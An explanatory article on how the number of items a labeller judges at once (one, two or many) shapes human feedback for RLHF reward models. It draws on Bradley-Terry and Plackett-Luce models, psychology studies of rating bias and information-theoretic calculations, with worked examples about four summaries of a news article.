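# One item, two items or many: how the number of items judged at once shapes human feedback for AI training

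## What are unary, binary and n-ary feedback, and how does a system learn from them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for goals that they can't write down as a formula, such as writing a good summary of a newspaper article. Most people who have read the article can tell whether a summary is good, or which of two summaries is better. A developer could also ask them to rank five summaries. The number of items that a person judges together in one query is the *arity* of the feedback. Feedback is unary for one item, binary for two, and n-ary for three or more.

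To train the system, developers first sample outputs from it, for example several summaries for each of a few thousand articles, and people (the labellers) judge them. The developers then train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from the labels to predict how good an output is. Finally, they train the original system by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that shifts it towards outputs the reward model scores higher. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, trace this workflow to experiments on Atari games and note that developers can repeat it several times, with fresh labels on the outputs of the partly trained system.

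Training uses a reward model because it can supply rewards immediately and as often as needed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person could in principle give every reward directly, but the effort would be impractical, training would have to wait for each answer, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers.

The model also takes in one output at a time and returns one number, even if labellers judged summaries in pairs or in fives. Every feedback format therefore needs a way to turn human judgements into a single score per item. This is simple for a 1–7 rating, but a comparison requires a statistical assumption about how people choose.

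RLHF is now one of several stages that follow a language model's initial training on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. Human preferences are now used for what Lambert describes as largely style, and subtle wishes that are hard to quantify. Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train the system directly on the labels without a separate reward model. Most large pipelines still rely mainly on choices between two outputs, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed.

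### One item or several

In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues use arity to describe whether a labeller evaluates an instance in isolation or relative to others. They built on *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes absolute feedback, about a single target, from relative feedback, which puts several targets in some order. Counting the targets also separates a choice between two summaries from a ranking of ten, both of which the older scheme classed as relative. In the survey's table, a direct critique of one output is unary, comparisons are "2+", and a question about which two of three clips of robot behaviour are most alike is ternary.

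The line between judging one item and judging several is not sharp, because someone who grades summaries all afternoon will remember the earlier ones. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback as relative only when the labeller explicitly contrasts the items in an immediate shared context. By that rule, four summaries graded one after another produce four unary judgements.

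A harder case is a screen showing four summaries, each with a score box. The 2023 scheme lets developers split the answer into four single-item labels if they assume conditional independence, which here means that the labeller would have given each summary the same score next to different summaries. Splitting the answer makes the data convenient to store, but the assumption is fairly strong because the labeller can see all four summaries at once.

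### What arity is not

Arity is easy to confuse with the *response scale*, the set of answers a labeller may give. In the interface that Metz and colleagues built for *RLHF-Blender*, an experimenter can set the two separately. Labellers rate items with a slider, which the experimenter can set to two positions or many. They order items by drag and drop, and the experimenter can change the number of items. Switching from a thumbs up or down to a 1–7 score changes the scale but leaves the arity at one.

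The scale can also have more levels when labellers compare two items. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, a language model for which labellers chose the better of two responses and then rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". In training, the developers merged the top two levels and discarded comparisons rated at the other two. Labellers had spent time on distinctions that were not used in training, and Liu and colleagues set out to avoid this waste.

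For full rankings, the number of possible orders grows with the number of items. Two items can be ranked in two orders, three in six, and four in 24.

The number of labellers per item is separate from both the number of items each person judges at once and the scale they use. Suppose five people each rate a summary thumbs up or thumbs down, and four choose thumbs up. The developer can combine their answers into a score of 80 per cent, but each person still judged one item on a two-point scale, so the feedback consists of five unary judgements. Metz and colleagues likewise treat feedback from several people on the same target as a separate dimension in the 2024 framework.

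Liu and colleagues suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of the population would prefer the first response. One labeller's graded answer then serves as an estimate of what a poll would find. This works only if labellers' estimates are right on average across the population, which Liu and colleagues state as the one assumption of their probability model. That assumption is demanding, because labellers have no poll results to guide them.

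### Two meanings of "binary"

The literature uses "binary feedback" for two different formats, sometimes within one paper. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024), it means a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single output. In a paper by Liu and colleagues from the same year, it means a choice between two responses. Both uses still appeared in 2026: *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* deals with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while *Beyond Binary Preferences* starts from pairs of responses. Kaufmann and colleagues define "binary" as feedback on two items, but a few paragraphs later use it for good-or-bad labels on one item.

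"Binary" can be confusing because it can refer to the number of possible answers or the number of items judged. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating and a forced choice between two items both have two possible answers, but the rating judges only one item. In their 2024 framework, Metz and colleagues deliberately class both as "binary" because they group feedback by the number of possible answers. By arity, which counts the items judged, only the forced choice is binary, and the thumb rating is unary.

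Jung and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reach different conclusions about binary feedback because they compare different things. Jung and colleagues compare methods for one item with methods for two, and report that their thumbs-based method does as well as DPO on a dataset of pairs. Liu and colleagues compare scales of two, three and five answers, all about pairs, and report that binary feedback trains a less accurate reward model than a finer scale does.

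### Four summaries, eight formats

Suppose a labeller reads four summaries of an article reporting that a town council has voted to close the public swimming pool. Summary A gives the decision, the reason and the date. B gives the decision and the reason but not the date. C reads well but gets the cost of repairs wrong. D is all about the history of the pool and never mentions the vote. The labeller thinks A is slightly better than B, both are better than C, and D is much worse than the other three. The table shows how the labeller would answer in each of the common formats.

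| Format | Items judged together | Possible answers | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 1 | 2 | A, B and C up; D down |
| Score from 1 to 7 | 1 | 7 | A 6, B 6, C 4, D 2 |
| Forced choice of two | 2 | 2 | A over B |
| Choice of two with ties | 2 | 3 | A and B about the same |
| Graded preference | 2 | 8, with four levels each way | A slightly better than B |
| Best of four | 4 | 4 | A is best |
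| Best and worst of four | 4 | 12 | A is best, D is worst |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 24 | A, then B, then C, then D |

Each unary row takes four queries to fill, and each of the other rows takes one. A single forced choice between A and B leaves out C and D, and comparing every pair would take six queries. Picking A as the best of the four settles the three pairs that include A, but not the other three. Also picking D as the worst leaves only the order of B and C unknown.

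Every row leaves out some of what the labeller thinks. The thumbs don't separate A from C, although C contains an error. The ranking separates them but doesn't show distances, so the small step from A to B looks the same as the large one from C to D. It also doesn't show whether A is any good, because four terrible summaries could be ranked too. A 1–7 score could in principle show order, distance and overall quality, if the labeller used the numbers consistently.

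### From a comparison to a score

To get scores out of comparisons, developers usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score and that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. With *r* for the score, the chance that a labeller picks A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

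Two items with equal scores each have a one-half chance of winning, and as the gap grows, the higher-scored item's chance approaches one. Suppose the hidden scores are 2 for A, 1.6 for B, 0.5 for C and −1 for D. A leads B by 0.4, which gives A a 60 per cent chance of beating B. A leads D by 3, which gives it a 95 per cent chance of beating D. The formula therefore predicts that a labeller will prefer B to A about 40 per cent of the time, but D to A only about 5 per cent of the time.

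To fit a reward model, developers work backwards from the recorded choices to the scores, adjusting the model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so less expected choices change the scores more. At the scores above, a choice of D over A moves the two scores about twenty times as strongly as a choice of A over D. These effects balance out if labellers choose D one time in twenty, as the formula predicts. If tired or careless labellers make such unexpected choices more often, the scores of good and bad summaries move closer together.

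The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves every probability the same, so comparisons alone can't fix where zero lies. This does no harm for many purposes, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model need only get the order right. The paper also points out that Bradley and Terry's model comes from games among many players, and that it isn't obvious why it should carry over to language models, where any one response is compared with very few others. A summary may appear in a single comparison, and the reward model then has to infer most of that summary's score from its similarity to other texts.

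To fit ties into this scheme, Liu and colleagues code a win for the first response as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5, so a tie pulls the two scores towards each other. Some interfaces also offer an "incomparable" button, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers drop the query when it is used. Developers usually split rankings into pairs. A ranking of *m* items contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so the ranking of four summaries contains six. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings split this way. The alternative is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item.

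Unary labels can go in more directly, since a 1–7 score can itself be the number that the reward model learns to predict. For thumbs, Jung and colleagues use a loss that looks very much like the one for pairs. It amounts to taking the chance of a thumbs-up as

$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - \delta)}}$$

where *r* is the item's score (here worked out from the trained system itself, with no separate reward model) and δ is a reference point. Set beside the Bradley-Terry formula, the only difference is that δ stands where the rival's score used to be. With δ at 0, summary C has a 62 per cent chance of a thumbs-up. Raise δ to 1 and the chance falls to 38 per cent, though C is the same text with the same score. The chance of A beating B stays at 60 per cent throughout. In a comparison the labeller has the reference point on the screen. With a thumb, the training method has to get it from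 somewhere, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* warns of bias when that somewhere is whatever batch of examples is being processed.

### Three claims about arity

Kaufmann and colleagues define arity and add three sentences on what they see as its consequences. Those sentences fairly summarize what people in the field tend to believe.

They claim that unary feedback suits detailed and descriptive comments but lacks any *grounding*, a reference point that gives the judgement its meaning, and so leaves the labeller responsible for staying consistent. The symbol δ is one way to write down this missing reference point. The formula does not show whether labellers really lack a standard of their own or carry a fairly steady one from item to item.

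Kaufmann and colleagues write that feedback on two or more items always has an implicit grounding, but that it depends on the items being comparable. Summaries A and B describe the same council vote, so the labeller can judge each against the other. If A were paired with a summary of a football match, the labeller would have little basis for comparison. They mention the same problem with robots, where two recordings may start from different conditions or show different tasks.

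The survey claims that a ranking, which is a form of n-ary feedback, can provide more information than a choice between two items and also puts a higher *cognitive load* on the labeller, meaning it takes up more of their limited working memory. The 2026 preprint repeats this almost unchanged and adds that the load grows with the length of the list. We can check the claim about information by calculation, at least for a labeller who makes no mistakes, but testing the claim about load requires experiments with people. The survey cites no such experiments where it makes this claim, or for its claims about unary and binary feedback.

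## What does a labeller measure a single item against?

A labeller who gives summary C a 4 out of 7 needs some idea of what a 4 looks like. If the screen shows only the article and the summary, the labeller has to supply that standard, perhaps from memory of other summaries, from the last few in the queue, or from a sense of how well this system usually does. Any of these can change while the summary stays the same, and the developer receives the score without knowing which standard the labeller used.

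### Judging tones one at a time

Psychologists have studied this problem with much simpler items. In one kind of experiment, each of several tones has a number, and a listener hears one tone at a time and tries to name its number. Miller (1956) reviewed the results in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Listeners never confused two or three tones that differed only in pitch and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. Spacing the tones further apart hardly helped. People who could tell five high tones apart in one series and five low tones in another still couldn't identify all ten together, so their hearing wasn't what limited them.

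Miller found similar limits for loudness, saltiness, the size of squares and other simple attributes. On average, people could tell apart six or seven levels without error, though the number ranged from three to about 15 depending on the attribute. A finer response scale didn't help when people judged the position of a pointer. Those who could answer with any number from 0 to 100 conveyed no more information about the position than those who had to choose from the positions actually in use.

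Miller's limit applies to things that vary in one respect, and summaries vary in many. When listeners rated tones on six attributes separately, they could distinguish about 150 kinds. A labeller can surely tell more than seven summaries apart. But a single score for overall quality combines all their differences into one number, and a 100-point scale may then record distinctions that the labeller can't make consistently. The first of Miller's three main ways around the limit was to make relative judgements instead of absolute ones.

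Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, proposed that people in these experiments were making relative judgements. The experimenter normally announces the right number after every answer. According to their model, the listener judges how far the new tone is from the last one and adds that distance to the last tone's number. If the last tone was a 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the answer is 6. The listener needs no lasting memory of what a 6 sounds like. The model also accounts for why errors lean towards the previous tone and slightly away from tones further back.

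Other psychologists disputed the model. In *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), Brown, Marley and Lacouture found that people were more accurate after a large jump between items, which the model could predict only by fitting other effects less well. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that with better parameter estimates the model did predict the improvement, but underestimated its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* describes two later experiments that again produced evidence against the model. In *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure* (2009), Stewart and Matthews accepted that people need some long-term knowledge of the categories when the items are unevenly spaced.

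The previous item may therefore be only part of the standard, but it does affect the answer. Stewart and colleagues knew of no experiment of this kind without strong order effects, and their critics in 2007 also counted these effects among the classical findings. A labeller who grades summaries has less information than the listeners did, because nobody gives the correct score after each summary.

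### What else is in the queue

Order also affects scores outside the psychology laboratory. For *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items got lower average scores the later they appeared, and the best item got somewhat higher ones. The paper attributes this to workers scoring cautiously at first, because something more extreme may be coming, and spreading their scores out once they know what the items are like.

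Text has the same problem. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several very subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective and got a lower subjectivity score than it might have elsewhere in the queue. This is one person's report, but a developer couldn't detect such a shift from the scores alone.

The quality of the whole batch can change grades more than the order of the items in it. In an earlier test, listeners had scored voices from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesis systems, from 1 to 5. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, played new listeners samples from only the best 11 of these sources, five of which were natural speech. Nobody in the earlier test had given any of these samples a 1, but many of the new listeners did. The source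 that came last in the new test scored 1.28 points lower than it had before, although its recordings hadn't changed.

The new listeners still gave high scores more often than low ones, even though they hadn't heard the poor systems. They had brought some standard of their own, so Kaufmann and colleagues go too far in claiming that single grades lack "any grounding". But that standard partly shifts with the batch being judged. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that this may explain why scores for Tacotron 2, a speech system, fell from 4.53 in its original 2018 paper to 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 one. The listeners, sentences and training data all differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the system may have seemed worse because its rivals had improved.

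### Grades that move as the learner improves

AI training creates the same conditions on purpose, because people grade the outputs of a system that is supposed to improve. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people adjust their grades to the learner's usual behaviour, known as its *policy*. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal on a grid quickly without crossing the green cells. After every step, they moved a slider that ran from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

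The dog's moves followed a script. In the first two rounds, some participants saw it walk straight through the green cells, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and some saw it take the best route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. Participants' feedback on the first step of that round depended on what their dog had done before. Those whose dog had walked through the green cells gave mild praise, averaging 9.8. Those whose dog had taken the roundabout route all along scolded it, averaging −18.3, as did those whose dog had taken the best route, averaging −10.8.

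MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an *advantage*, the difference between the value of an action and the value of carrying on as usual:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here *Q* is the expected total reward if the learner takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy π, and *V* is the expected total if it follows π from the start. If an action is worth 5, its grade is +3 for a learner that usually gets 2 and −3 for one that usually gets 8. Both grades are correct, but they cancel out if a developer pools them as scores for the action.

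This experiment probably overstates the risk for labellers who grade finished summaries. The participants knew they were teaching, they had seen how the dog used to behave, and the slider offered treats and punishments, which encourage people to respond to progress. A labeller told to grade a text's quality has less reason to reward improvement. Still, developers often collect new grades as training goes on, and the speech results suggest that a 5 from the first round may not mean the same as a 5 from the last. Kaufmann and colleagues see this as a point in favour of comparisons, because a developer can choose the second item on the screen but can't easily control the baseline a labeller has in mind.

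### Two labellers with the same opinion

Labellers also differ in how they use the numbers. Suppose two of them read the four summaries of the article about the swimming pool, and both think A is best, then B, C and D, with equal steps between them. One is lenient and uses only the top of the 1–7 scale, while the other is stricter and uses all of it. To save money, the developer collects one grade per summary: the strict labeller grades A and C, and the lenient one grades B and D.

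| Summary | Lenient labeller would give | Strict labeller would give | Grade on record | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 (strict) | 1.34 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 (lenient) | 0.45 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3 (strict) | −0.45 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 4 (lenient) | −1.34 |

On record, D beats C by a point, although both labellers think D is worse. The reversal comes entirely from who graded what.

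A common fix is per-labeller normalisation, in which the developer subtracts each labeller's average from their scores and divides the results by the standard deviation of those scores, a measure of their spread. If the developer knows how both labellers would score all four summaries, the lenient labeller's average is 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.12, and the strict one's is 4 with a standard deviation of 2.24. After normalisation, the two labellers' scores match exactly, and D drops back below C.

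Normalisation works this well because both labellers graded the same four summaries. Suppose instead the lenient labeller sees only A and B, and the strict one only C and D. Their raw grades are 7, 6, 3 and 1, which happen to be in the right order. Normalisation turns them into 1, −1, 1 and −1, so C ties with A and beats B. It has removed a real difference between the two batches as if it were a difference between the two labellers. Large batches and random assignment make this error less likely, but a developer who gives the hard articles to the most experienced labellers should expect it.

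Normalisation also removes information about how good the summaries are overall. Every labeller's average becomes zero, so if all four summaries were useless, the best of them would still score well above average. It also removes strictness that a labeller may have good reasons for, such as believing that a news summary without a date has failed.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

Differences this large do occur among experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting judge 150 paintings, divided equally into three categories with five experts each. Each expert scored the 50 paintings in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of those paintings on the same five criteria, with ties allowed. The comparisons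 covered 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category. The study collected 3,750 scores and 45,900 comparative judgements.

The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10 per cent of the time, and another did so 81 per cent of the time. Some of this spread may reflect the paintings, since each group of five experts saw a different set of 50. The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 0 if rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. It averaged 0.795 for rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings from scores.

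Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage in control analyses with equal numbers of judgements and of experts for both formats. They ran these controls because the comparisons had supplied more data. Each expert gave a painting one score for a quality such as composition but compared it with about 24 other paintings, and the comparisons took roughly 108 hours of expert time in all, against 7 for the scores. The advantage also appears in single judgements. All five experts agreed on 42.4 per cent of choices when they compared 612 pairs of paintings directly, and on 28.7 per cent when their scores were converted into choices on the same pairs, with equal scores counted as ties.

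The experts always scored the paintings before comparing them, so they already knew the paintings, which may have helped the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also supported the scoring with reference paintings for the different score levels, which stayed available in a side panel. Ordinary labellers often work without such help, and their scores could differ more.

Personal habits affected the comparisons too. One expert never called a tie, while another called one in about a quarter of cases. Experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

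### The missing zero

In a comparison, the labeller measures each item only against the other one on the screen. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fix where zero lies on the score scale, and because labellers usually compare outputs for the same prompt, zero can lie in a different place for every prompt. In the earlier example, the hidden scores were 2 for A, 1.6 for B, 0.5 for C and −1 for D. Four summaries of a football report that all get the result wrong might have hidden scores of −3, −3.4, −4.5 and −6. Each is five points below its counterpart, so the formula predicts the same choices within each set. A reward model could therefore give the best football summary a 2 as well and fit the labels perfectly.

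*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should test a reward model on new comparisons and on the behaviour it produces, rather than treat its raw score as a measure of worth. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further and casts doubt on whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the order of the items, if comparisons are the only way to observe it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often labellers choose one item over another also determines the distance between the two scores, but only if the formula describes the labellers correctly.

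The missing zero matters when a system has to decide whether any of several answers to a prompt is fit to show. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) studied a common method in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If all the answers are bad, the method returns the least bad one. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers the method returned more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32.

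Two items can serve as reference points for each other only if they attempt the same task. Tying the scales of two prompts together by comparing a pool summary with a football summary would require a labeller to grade how well each serves its own article and then compare the grades, so the comparison would have all the difficulties of single grades.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe a way to handle robot recordings that start from different positions. The labeller marks moments within one recording where the robot makes progress or falls back, so the starting conditions are the same. However, labellers may concentrate on short actions that are easy to judge and neglect the long-term goal.

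### Rubrics, anchors and a "both bad" button

Developers can also show labellers a standard when they grade one item at a time. A rubric describes what each score means, and an anchor is an example item with a known score. The painting experts had both, yet one of them still gave extreme scores eight times as often as another. The study had no group without these aids, so it can't show how much worse the scores would have been without them.

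Anchors don't fully prevent the other samples in a batch from affecting a sample's score. Cooper and Yamagishi cite listening tests in which people heard several samples alongside a reference recording and one or more anchors. When the experimenters kept the anchors the same but changed the share of good and bad samples, the scores still changed.

Anchors can also help convert comparisons into scores after the labelling is over. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings, then fitted a curve to place them on a scale from 1 to 5. To anchor the curve, they used up to two paintings at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4, whose scores the experts had largely agreed on. Two statistical methods gave final scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with these anchors and by 0.28 without them, so the anchors made the result more stable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that whether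 a 3 is the right score for a given painting still depends on the experts who chose it.

The simplest remedy for comparisons is an extra answer option. For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected over 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech in ten Indian languages from more than 1,900 people, who could choose a winner or answer "both good" or "both bad". The researchers ranked the systems with a Bradley-Terry model, whose standard form does not distinguish between those last two answers. The best system scored 1,129 and the worst 806. These scores show that listeners preferred the best system to the worst, but not whether they found either acceptable. HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset for training language models, included a label for pairs in which neither response was valid. Rho and Lee point out that its makers removed those pairs before training.

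Rho and Lee use the rejections instead. They treat "none of these" as one more item in the choice and set its score to zero. With two answers on the screen, the chance that the labeller rejects both is

$$P(\text{reject both}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

where *R* is an answer's score above or below the point at which the labeller would rather have nothing. If the hidden scores in the example are on this scale, labellers reject the pair of A and B about 7 per cent of the time, and the two best football summaries about 92 per cent of the time. The two sets now leave different records, although the gaps within them are the same. In Rho and Lee's tests, a system that held back answers with scores below a threshold let through 70 per cent fewer unacceptable ones.

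However, the zero point of the "reject both" button depends on labellers judging each item alone, and the screen gives them no standard for doing so. Rho and Lee let the threshold vary with the prompt, since people may forgive more in a poem than in a factual answer, but their model has no term for the individual labeller. A strict labeller will press the button more readily than a lenient one, so the developer has the same problem pooling their answers as with 1–7 scores.

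## How much information can one answer carry?

A feedback format limits the answers a labeller can give, and the number of possible answers limits how much a developer can learn from each one. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures this in *bits*. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. With *N* possible answers, one answer conveys at most log₂ *N* bits. The table gives this maximum for the four summaries of the swimming pool article.

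| Format | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits | Ceiling per summary judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Forced choice of two | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Choice of two with ties | 3 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Graded preference, four levels each way | 8 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.58 | 0.90 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.58 | 1.15 |

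Kaufmann and colleagues are right that a ranking can provide more information than a choice between two items. However, a labeller has to read four summaries to rank them, and scoring each of the four from 1 to 7 can provide more information still, up to 11.2 bits in total. The maximum information per item rises with the length of a ranking, but it exceeds that of a 1–7 score only when the ranking has at least 17 items.

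A 100-point score has a higher ceiling still, at 6.64 bits, but Miller's pointer experiment showed that extra levels need not add any information. The ceiling depends only on the number of possible answers, while how much a developer learns also depends on how reliably the labeller chooses among them and on what the developer already knew.

### What noise does to a bit

With the hidden scores used earlier, the Bradley-Terry formula gives B a 75 per cent chance of beating C. Suppose a developer has no idea which of the two is better and asks one labeller. If *p* is the chance that the labeller picks the better summary, the answer conveys

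$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For *p* = 0.75 this is 1 − 0.31 − 0.50, or about 0.19. The labeller is wrong only a quarter of the time, but the answer loses four-fifths of its value because the developer can't tell which answers are wrong. At *p* = 0.5 the labeller might as well toss a coin, and the answer conveys nothing.

The loss depends heavily on the pair. A comparison of A and B, which the labeller gets right 60 per cent of the time, conveys about 0.03 bits, while a comparison of A and D conveys about 0.7. Asking more people adds information, but slowly. If five labellers independently compare B and C, their answers together convey at most 0.94 bits, and the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time.

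These figures assume that the developer started with no opinion. A developer who was already 95 per cent sure that B was better would learn only about 0.04 bits from the same labeller's answer. The developer may therefore learn little from an easy comparison, even though the answer is reliable. The answer to a close comparison is hard to predict, but it is mostly noise.

Scores also carry less information in practice than the maximum possible. The lenient labeller who uses only grades 4 to 7 has four possible answers instead of seven, which lowers the maximum from 2.81 bits to 2. Some of the remaining information reflects the labeller's habits rather than the summary. Only experiments with people can show how much noise each format has in practice.

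### One ranking, three choices

The Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining item, lets us work out how noise affects a ranking. If σ(1) is the item in first place and σ(2) the item in second, the chance of a particular ranking of *K* items is

$$P(\sigma) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_{\sigma(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{\sigma(j)}}}$$

Each fraction is the chance of one choice, and the last fraction is always 1 because only one item remains. With two items, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

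The hidden scores of 2, 1.6, 0.5 and −1 give A, B, C and D weights of 7.39, 4.95, 1.65 and 0.37. To produce the ranking A, B, C, D, the labeller makes three choices:

- A is the best of four, with a chance of 7.39 / 14.36, or 51 per cent.
- B is the best of the remaining three, with a chance of 4.95 / 6.97, or 71 per cent.
- C is better than D, with a chance of 1.65 / 2.02, or 82 per cent.

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 30 per cent chance that a labeller who follows the model returns the correct order, even though it is the most likely of the 24 possible orders. The exact reverse order appears about once in 800 rankings.

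Now suppose the developer knows the four hidden scores but not which summary has which, so that all 24 orders are equally likely at first. Under the model, a full ranking then conveys 1.46 bits on average, well below its ceiling of 4.58. A comparison of two summaries chosen at random conveys 0.37 bits, and a choice of the best of four conveys 0.48. The ranking still conveys about four times as much as a comparison, but the best-of-four choice conveys only about a third more, even though its ceiling is twice as high. The scores of A and B are so close that the top choice is often a toss-up between them, and the answer leaves the other three summaries unranked.

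These figures may overstate the advantage of rankings. In the Plackett-Luce model, the odds of choosing A over B are the same whether or not C and D are also on the screen. The model also assumes that labellers never get tired or lose track, so they choose between the last two items as carefully as if they were the only two. If ranking makes people less careful, part of the advantage disappears.

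### Six pairs that are not six answers

A ranking of the four summaries contains six pairs. A labeller who compared each pair separately could give 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of answers. Only 24 of them fit a consistent order, and the other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

A ranking can't contain a cycle, so some of its pairs follow from others. Once the labeller has put A above B and B above C, placing A above C adds no new evidence. Mistakes can also affect several pairs at once. If a labeller drags D to the top by mistake, splitting the ranking into pairs turns that one slip into three wrong comparisons, one with each of the other summaries. Treating the pairs as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

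Separate comparisons can also help a developer detect a labeller who answers at random. Random answers to all six comparisons will contradict each other 62.5 per cent of the time, whereas a random ranking is always consistent.

Splitting a ranking into pairs can still lead to the right scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the method used for InstructGPT, which splits rankings into pairs, with one that fits the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings. They assumed that labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model, that an item's score is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, and that rankings are short. Under these assumptions, both methods approach the true weights as rankings accumulate, but with many rankings the whole-ranking method's estimates vary less around those weights.

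Zhu and colleagues also tested both methods on up to 500 simulated rankings of four or nine items. The whole-ranking method made smaller errors, and its lead was larger with nine items. However, the simulation favoured this method because the artificial labellers followed exactly the formula it assumes. The mathematical guarantees for a limited number of rankings favour split pairs instead. The error bound for whole rankings gets worse as *K* grows, with a factor of *K*⁴ under the square root, while the bound for split pairs has no such factor. The paper attributes this to a loose proof rather than a real weakness of the method.

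InstructGPT's developers also trained the features along with the weights, so the assumption of fixed features doesn't hold there. In any case, the comparison is between two ways of using the same rankings, so it doesn't show whether a developer should ask for rankings or for separate comparisons.

### What a larger choice can save

For the simpler task of picking the best item from a set, there is a result on the value of larger sets. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018), in *PAC Ranking from Pairwise and Listwise Queries*, considered a developer who wants to put *n* items in approximately the right order with as few queries as possible. The developer chooses each set in the light of earlier answers, and the labeller picks the best item in it. In the hardest cases, the number of queries must be at least proportional to

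$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

Here δ is the accepted risk of failure, and ε is the largest difference in score at which the developer will accept two items being ranked in the wrong order. These scores are the weights from the Plackett-Luce formula, rescaled so that the best item has a score of 1. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the set, so showing ten items at a time instead of two can reduce the number of queries by at most a constant factor in these cases.

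The result assumes that the best item's score is at most *C* times the worst item's. The four summaries have rescaled scores of 1, 0.67, 0.22 and 0.05, so *C* would have to be at least 20.

Ren and colleagues proved the bound by imitating a labeller's choice with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their procedure picks an item from the set at random and gives it a thumbs-up with a probability equal to its score. After a thumbs-down, it picks at random again, and it stops at the first thumbs-up. Under the model, this selects each item exactly as often as a labeller would. It takes about two ratings on average for the four summaries, and never more than *C* on average for any set. Choosing the best of a hundred items therefore can't carry more information than a limited number of these noisy ratings.

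A constant factor can still matter to someone who pays for labels. In simulations with ten items, larger sets required fewer queries, although the theoretical bound stayed the same. The restriction on scores also matters. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen, Li and Mao showing that when scores vary widely, choosing from *l* items can cut the number of queries needed to find the top items by up to a factor of *l*.

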